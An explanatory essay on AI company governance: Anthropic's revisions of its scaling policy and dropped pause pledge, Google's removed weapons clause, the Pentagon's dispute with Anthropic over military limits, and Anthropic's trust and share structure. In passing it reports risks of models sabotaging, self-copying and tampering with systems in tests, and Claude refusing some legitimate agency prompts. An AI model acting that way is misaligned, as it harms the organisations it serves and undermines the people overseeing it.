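Seven OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, left in 2020 and 2021 to start Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said the group thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also said that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had clashed personally. Futurism attributes the split to OpenAI's decision to take billions of dollars from Microsoft and close off its technology. These explanations could all be true. The safety explanation makes Anthropic look good, and the company recruits on its reputation for caution, so the reports of a personal conflict are a useful corrective.

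Anthropic's founders cared about AI's benefits as well as its safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He went into AI in 2014 to speed up medicine and was working on AI's risks by 2016. He says his co-founders and staff have struggled with both considerations since the company began. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

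The group's answer was a strategy they called a "race to the top". Anthropic would push other companies to copy its precautions by building powerful AI carefully and succeeding commercially. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way this works. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

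The founders had unusually similar aims, but their shared plan required a company near the front of AI development. A long pause would address their fear of catastrophe but endanger that plan. They resembled the uniform lab in the earlier voting example, where everyone would abandon a promise at the same level of sacrifice.

### How the pledge worked

The first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons, and it required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) explains that it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and hoped to define them later.

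Staff had to test models every few months. A model was supposed to be far enough below a dangerous threshold that six times as much effective computing power (which accounts for better methods) would not push it over. If a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company had to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

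Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so nobody outside the company had to agree to a change. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the first version also let the company loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was heading for imminent catastrophe.

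Many people nevertheless took the pledge as firm, partly because Anthropic's staff told them to. When a critic complained that the policy didn't say when the company would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the discussion under Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them even if they later wanted to back out. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a post by an early advocate, argued more cautiously that Anthropic's policy made a pause more likely if safeguards fell behind but could not replace regulation.

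### Four versions in twenty months

Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the pledge but loosened the rules around it. Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from danger. It extended the gap between some tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin, because the science of testing could not support such a precise number. A model that reached the threshold for copying itself and surviving on its own would now prompt more testing instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards.

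At the same time, the company admitted that it had missed some of the old requirements. One round of tests was three days late, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin (Anthropic, 2026). These lapses were small and Anthropic could have hidden them, but it relaxed both rules after missing them.

The exception based on rivals' actions also grew. Under version 2.0, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

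Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for help with state weapons programmes. It also ended the promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Hubinger had relied on a similar promise when he defended the policy, because it was supposed to stop the company from reaching ASL-3 without knowing when to halt next.

Version 2.2 followed in May 2025 and no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that a weapons catastrophe was more likely to come from many users getting around a model's safeguards than from an employee stealing the model. That is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month that it first activated ASL-3 safeguards and so had to meet it.

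The next threshold was for AI that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this point, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. It published a report on sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0.

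### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February. It separates the steps the company will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | No training or release, with an exception for careless rivals | No general duty to stop; a duty to delay in two situations |
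| Safeguards promised unilaterally | Standards for two levels beyond current abilities | At least the existing ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological risks, plus narrower promises elsewhere |
| Security against theft by states | Required for some future models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates research | First trigger at the level of an entry-level researcher | Trigger when AI could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
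| Plans | Broad standards for later levels | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Reports on abilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
| Outside review | Expert input | A published review, required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits important information |
| Amendment rule | The board, after consulting the trust | The same |

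Both duties to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means those past the research threshold in the table. Under the first, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Under the second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

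Neither duty covers the situation that most worries people, a close race in which one competitor is careless. That situation is also likely, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that delays under the first duty could also soon be free of it, because the delay uses up the lead that makes the duty apply.

Williams and Freund, researchers writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI in a personal capacity, say the old policy began with strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals were careless, whereas the new one begins with weaker safeguards that Anthropic will raise if rivals are careful or far behind.

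The new version is stricter in one respect. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve each Risk Report. But if their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies already create, the board and the trust must both approve it.

### Reasons and replies

The policy's main argument is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the company was making a U-turn.

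Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had hoped that governments and competitors would act once a model crossed a threshold, but it proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. The US government had also shifted its priorities towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also cites a RAND report according to which one of the highest security standards, meant to protect against the most capable states, was "currently not possible".

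Another reason is that the pledge could distort the company's judgement. Staff had a motive to decide that a model hadn't crossed a threshold if saying it had might lead to a pause. This is a fair objection to the old policy, but it is also an admission that the burden of keeping a promise can affect what people at Anthropic conclude about danger.

The board reportedly approved the change unanimously. Opinion outside the company was divided. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reports but thought Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk weren't keeping up. He also worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm.

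Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but warmed to it. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they preferred an honest retreat to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still feared that other companies would copy the retreat without adopting the new reports, and they pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress. It could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, for example, or required the board to approve the release of its most capable models.

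Mowshowitz agreed that it was better to drop the pledge openly than to break it quietly later. But he insisted that Anthropic had broken a promise that had led some people to join the company or defend it, and that it should stop using the word "commitment". His strongest point is that the old exception applied when a rival had passed a threshold or was about to, while version 3.0 allows Anthropic to cross the threshold first.

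Some staff accepted part of this criticism. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who thought version 3.0 an improvement, wrote that he felt something like grief for the spirit of version 1.0. He said that he and others had shown poor judgement in making the early commitments sound more ironclad than they were. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended the freedom to revise, writing that he would have wanted a far less ambitious first policy if he had expected people to treat changes as inherently suspect. That argument works for technical details, but others have little reason to rely on a promise that its maker can drop whenever keeping it seems unwise.

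### A delay that no rule required

No later version has clearly restored the pledge. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but did not require it to. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. After version 3.4 took effect in July, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August listed changes to thresholds, the dates that reports cover, and redaction and review.

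The new measures have had some effect. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the August report raised one risk rating from "very low" to "low" after Anthropic's models carried out cyberattacks during tests. That rating covers smaller hazards, such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems. Anthropic also finished an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons filters almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Neither result made Anthropic fall behind its competitors.

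Anthropic's public position on speed moved further. In June the company said that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It still thought that a pause by one company would mostly let others take the lead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. By September Amodei was writing that "we must slow the pace". In October the company promised in its roadmap that it would have a framework on the speed of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

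Anthropic then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. The delay came nine months after Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, and no such promise required it.

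The six-week delay is evidence against the view that Anthropic dropped the pledge because it would never accept a delay. It is weaker evidence that the pledge was unnecessary, because Anthropic chose the length and can end the delay when it likes. Mowshowitz had written in April that he would publicly admit his mistake if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious cost, but six weeks may not qualify. In December, he wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't.

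### Why did people with shared aims drop it?

Anthropic says it gave up the pledge because of competition, and a comparison with OpenAI supports this. OpenAI had very different leaders, yet it had added its own clause about careless rivals ten months earlier. But competition had not yet forced Anthropic to drop the pledge. Version 3.0 describes a race but says "this situation has not yet arisen", and the company had put ASL-3 in place at what it called reasonable cost. Anthropic was acting on a disadvantage it expected, and the old exception already covered many of the cases it feared. Williams and Freund answer that using the exception would have tempted the company to understate the risk it was adding. That is a reason to rewrite the exception, but not obviously to let Anthropic cross a threshold first.

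The evidence for the belief explanation is stronger here than it was at OpenAI. According to Thomas, many staff could follow early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, more than a year before it appeared. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how governments and competitors would behave. Hubinger said people should now put less faith in the original theory, because it depended on the promises becoming law. Anthropic also paid for other ways of pursuing the same goal. It answered in writing whether it would slow down if careful competitors did, by promising to match them.

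Two facts weaken this explanation. First, Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 with the pledge intact after that internal discussion had begun, so staff knew more about whether the pledge would last than the outsiders relying on it did. Second, some of the apparent change of mind came from a new author, Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the pledge. Both Thomas and Habryka say that he had always treated such promises as less binding than his colleagues did.

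The first of two motive explanations is that newcomers diluted the founders' aims. Anthropic's growth may have made the decision to change the policy easier, but it doesn't look like the main cause. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and three former employees and two other people familiar with it told Nolan that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety culture. But the Amodeis were still in charge, the board made the decision, and ordinary staff had no vote. Habryka thinks the people who drafted the original policy were almost certainly involved in changing it.

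In the other form, the founders and early staff came to have more to lose. A commenter on Karnofsky's post was astonished that so few people mentioned the conflict of interest, since Amodei would become a billionaire when the company listed its shares. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, so he also stood to gain. Amodei says the theory behind the company "remains the same", but someone whose aims had shifted might sincerely say that too. The founders' pledges to give away most of their wealth don't settle whether their aims shifted either.

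The founders probably kept their aims but came to believe that pausing unilaterally would defeat those aims. That belief also suited their financial interests, which is a reason to be less confident in it. Their agreement with each other did not protect the pledge and may even have made it easier to drop, because nearly everyone with power over it shared the plan to stay near the front of AI development, and the amendment rule gave nobody else a veto. A founder with a blocking vote who wanted only to prevent a catastrophe might have held out for a narrower exception.

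Anthropic's internal drafts from 2025 would help show whether beliefs or motives better explain the change. A focus on blurry thresholds and impossible security standards would support the first explanation, and discussion of revenue or the share price would support the second. It would also help to know whether staff with large shareholdings favoured the change more than recent recruits with few shares. Karnofsky has said he keeps a document setting out when he would favour a unilateral pause. If he published it, outsiders could check his later decisions against conditions he chose in advance.

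Anthropic's promise to pause would be tested hardest if it alone had a highly capable model and no rival was close. Its policy would then require it to delay until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained, and it could not use competition as a reason to go ahead.

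## What happened to limits on military use at Google and Anthropic?

Anthropic's new risk policy, which omitted the pause pledge, took effect on 24 February 2026. The same day, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave the company three days to drop its last two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and military contractor. Google had deleted its promise on weapons a year earlier without facing such a threat.

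### The terms of DeepMind's sale

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, set conditions when they sold the company to Google in January 2014. Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy a year later that the agreement barred military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. The founders also obtained an ethics board, but Google never disclosed who was on it, and by several accounts it met only once, in 2015.

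DeepMind's founders then tried to become less dependent on Google's goodwill. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring, and a review body made up mostly of Google executives was to oversee the work. By then DeepMind had little bargaining power. It had been losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and in 2019 its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when Facebook also wanted to buy the company.

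In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. The combined lab builds the Gemini models, which Google sells through its cloud business, so it is hard to say what a ban on military use of "DeepMind's technology" would now cover. Google has not published the agreement under which it bought DeepMind, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban had an end date or whether anyone could enforce it.

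### Project Maven and the weapons clause

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Google's role became widely known inside the company in early 2018. That April, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, writing that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asking for a policy against ever building warfare technology. They also warned that the work would damage public trust and make it harder to recruit. The number of signers later reached about 4,000, or roughly 5% of the workforce, and about a dozen people resigned.

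Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. Robert Work, who had set up Maven when he was deputy defense secretary, argued that it might save hundreds of soldiers or civilians from attack. Maven's supporters also thought that a democracy's armed forces should have its best technology, and that if Google withdrew, a less careful company might take its place.

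In June 2018 Google said it would let the contract lapse, and a week later it published its AI principles. The weapons clause was much narrower than the letter's demand, because it covered only technology whose main purpose was to injure people. A system that helps analysts sort footage could arguably have been allowed under that clause. Google said it would keep working with the military on matters such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

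The protesters won partly because their demand would cost Google little. The Maven contract was worth about $9 million, although leaked emails showed that Google's sales staff hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. That October Google also withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, citing its principles and its lack of some required certifications, so it may not have won the contract anyway. By December 2022 it was sharing a successor contract worth up to $9 billion with three competitors, while the weapons clause was still in force.

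Later protests achieved less. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government that it shares with Amazon. In August TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees, again about 5% of staff, had signed a letter asking the lab to end its military contracts. Google removed the weapons clause in February 2025. That April the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff wanted to join a trade union, partly because Google had removed the clause, and that at least five people had resigned. Google did not restore the clause. In December 2025 Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform.

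Google justified dropping the weapons clause by citing global competition and the need for democracies to lead, but competition alone is a weak explanation, since Amazon and Microsoft were already eager for military work in 2018. The value of the work had changed since then, and so had the way Google's leaders saw the world. Hassabis, who had asked for a military ban in 2014, co-signed the announcement that dropped the clause. He may sincerely have concluded that a more dangerous world called for a different policy. But he had asked for the ban as the head of a small lab that feared its buyer, Google, and by 2025 he was running AI research for Google.

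### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic never shared the Google protesters' wish to stay out of war. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

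In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that to join GenAI.mil it must remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the talks, that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given what a mistake could do. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough, whatever the Pentagon's intentions.

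At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He said that if the company didn't agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop the limits, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop anyone affiliated with the department from partnering with it. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei said publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

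### The case for "all lawful uses"

The government's main argument was that elected officials in Congress and the White House should decide how the military uses AI, rather than the unelected head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this view, the limits did not protect the public from anything the department planned to do, but they gave a supplier a say in how to interpret them during a war.

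As a practical example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing incoming missiles might have no time to call. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it. Joel Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argued more generally that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military can't rely on a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

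Amodei accepted much of this. He said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. It also found that the company cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

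The government's case is a good reason to buy AI from someone else, since armies need suppliers they can count on, but a much weaker reason to treat a company as a possible saboteur. Parnell's assurance doesn't settle the surveillance question, because Anthropic was worried about uses that might turn out to be legal.

### What refusing cost

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Fortune's *Judge* (2026) recounts. In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

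The formal designation of 3 March was narrower than Hegseth's post, but it still worried customers, and more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue.

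Those billions were a forecast, and a preliminary injunction on 26 March suspended most of the measures. The company's later share sale suggests that investors did not think the dispute had crippled it. But *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers by September. The work moved included the software that the data company Palantir runs for Project Maven, the programme Google had left in 2018. Michael added that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute's merits, because the leading developer changes so often.

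Anthropic kept negotiating after the designation. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The talks failed, which is partly why the limits survived. Without the drafts from that week, it is hard to know whether Anthropic was about to win its two limits or accept softer wording.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled in the first case on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused a law meant to counter sabotage by adversaries. She noted that the Pentagon had called Anthropic hostile while pursuing a contract with it. She struck down the designation and blocked the presidential ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but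 did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

The challenge to the second designation went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

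The two rulings concern different statutes, so the second did not overturn the first, but they differ on why the government acted. Lin's court had unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot access a model once it is deployed, so it is hard to imagine the company deliberately shutting one down. Katsas's concern also covers a model that refuses a task because of how Anthropic trained it. Something similar happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

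On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, without a settlement. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the Washington court ruled. Fortune expected the government to fight her August decision too.

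Neither court enforced Anthropic's limits. Lin protected the company's right to argue for them in public, but Anthropic could have dropped them the next day without breaking her order. In its agreement with OpenAI, California had pressed the company to keep its promises, whereas here a government was pressing Anthropic to abandon its own. A court could at most protect Anthropic from reprisal.

### Why these limits and not the pause?

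Anthropic dropped its pledge and refused the Pentagon in the same week largely by coincidence. Its staff had been discussing a policy like the one that replaced the pledge since January 2025, and the dispute with the Pentagon began that autumn. The company therefore didn't invent its red lines to distract from dropping the pledge, even if the refusal softened the reaction to that news.

The military limits were narrow. Anthropic could refuse two uses and still sell Claude for almost everything else, whereas a pause might have halted its main work. Anyone who read the contract could also tell whether Anthropic had given in, while the pause pledge depended on the staff's own judgement of unclear thresholds. The military's compliance was harder to check, because Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing the policy. A breach could go unnoticed for years.

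The limits were also easier to keep because they were already in Anthropic's agreements. The Pentagon needed the company's signature to remove them, so Amodei could keep them by declining to sign. Keeping the pause pledge at a dangerous threshold, by contrast, would have required him to order his own researchers to stop. Google could delete its weapons clause without anyone else's signature.

There is little direct evidence of what Anthropic's staff thought, but people with very different motives had reason to support these limits. Someone who fears AI that acts unpredictably would not want Claude choosing whom to kill, and someone who fears concentrated power would not want it watching a whole population. Even an employee who strongly supported the armed forces could accept the limits, since nearly all other military work remained open. By contrast, the Google letter of 2018 asked the company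 to leave the business of war altogether, which supporters of national defence could hardly sign. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

Broad staff support can't be the whole explanation, because thousands of signatures did not keep Google's clause in place. The clearer difference is that Anthropic's leaders themselves wanted the limits. Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and made the same case in private emails to Michael. Google's executives had adopted their clause under pressure from staff, and could drop it once that pressure weakened.

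The contract at stake was small, worth at most $100 million a year, or about a thousandth of what Anthropic later raised in its public offering. The threatened punishment could have done much more damage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military and supply Anthropic with computing power, so if they had obeyed Hegseth's post to the letter, Anthropic might have been unable to train its models. Amodei had heard a version of this threat two days before he refused. He may have expected the courts to block it, as Lin's did, but he couldn't have been sure, so Anthropic risked a greater loss than it ended up suffering.

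The refusal probably helped the company's reputation with researchers who worry about AI, and once Amodei had stated it publicly, backing down would have been embarrassing. But Anthropic told the courts that the designation had damaged its name, and its business customers were asking anxious questions as it prepared to list its shares. A company that cared only about its image could have found safer ways to improve it.

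Anthropic argued against pausing because rivals would carry on regardless. The same argument applies to military work, since OpenAI made its deal within hours and the Pentagon soon replaced Claude. If Anthropic cared only about the effect on the world, it had a similar reason to drop both promises. It may have kept the military limits because many people feel more responsible for what their own product does than for what they fail to prevent. A developer can keep a promise never to build a killing machine whatever its rivals do, but a promise to pause achieves its purpose only if they slow down too. Anthropic could also stay near the front of AI development without surveillance contracts, so its founders did not have to choose between these limits and the plan they shared.

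Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance may not last equally long. It objects to autonomous weapons mainly because today's models are too unreliable, and to domestic surveillance because it sees it as a violation of fundamental rights. Better models will weaken the first objection, because they will be safer to trust with a weapon, but strengthen the second, because they will be more effective at watching people.

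## Can a trust or founders' shares protect a mission after investors arrive?

Dario Amodei could refuse the Pentagon in February 2026 partly because the people who ran Anthropic agreed with him. In November the company sold shares to the public, and most of the buyers presumably want the price to rise. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and a single share belonging to the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Together, the trust and the founders' share make it very hard for investors to take over the company, but they do much less to stop the founders from changing its direction, especially if the staff agree with them.

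### How the trust works

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it explained that a public benefit corporation's directors are not directly accountable to the public. It set up the trust so that trustees with no financial stake would choose most of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers, said the trustees would gain this power "over time". The trustees have had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), an account of the final prospectus.

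The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed that prospectus. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October.

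Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. They choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. This keeps investors from packing the trust, but a complacent group of trustees could keep choosing people like themselves.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the October filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), the German version of a Wall Street Journal report, calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. It can do so in a few cases, such as the Risk Reports that need its approval. Otherwise the trustees have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them.

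To do that in time, the trustees need advance notice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an October 2026 forum post, examined the charter in force just before the share sale. The charter required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. This notice gives the trustees a chance to act through their directors, but they cannot veto the actions themselves.

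The trust agreement also lets the company enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. It gives no such power to the public or to officials like the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's nonprofit. Stockholders have much more reason to sue trustees for neglecting profits than for neglecting safety, so this kind of enforcement mostly guards against trustees who are too strict about safety.

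### What changed when Anthropic sold shares

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes before the offering. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that plans to give them some were already under way in the summer, to protect them from outside shareholders. Anthropic then asked its existing shareholders to approve the new structure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Those shareholders were giving up influence, but they were about to own stock they could sell on an exchange.

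The October filing set out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other stockholders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share |
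| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The final prospectus kept the 50.1% and assigned four board seats to the trust and three to the general vote. The October version had left the price and number of shares blank. Anthropic (2026) set both on 18 November, when it announced that it would sell almost all the shares itself. Existing stockholders sold only about 24 million shares, worth roughly $2 billion, so the offering mainly raised money for Anthropic rather than for insiders.

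The board changed too. According to loops, before the offering ordinary stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had their own seat, held by Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. The general vote now fills all three seats, so the founders can decide who fills the former investor seat.

Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah hold the founders' share. Ben Mann, another co-founder, has no part in it. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

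### If investors want something the founders don't

Suppose a large fund buys Anthropic stock and proposes that the company cut its safety research to raise profits. Even if every Class A holder votes for the proposal, it gets only 49.9% of the vote, and the founders can defeat it with their single share. Anthropic warned buyers in the October filing, as Lichtenberg quotes it, that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The fund can't win by buying more stock, and Anthropic can issue new Class A shares without diluting the founders' votes.

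Amazon and Google have even less voting power, though their stakes are 14.6% and 13.4%, according to the final prospectus. Both hold Class N stock, as do the seven companies that bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the offering, among them Google, Microsoft and the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

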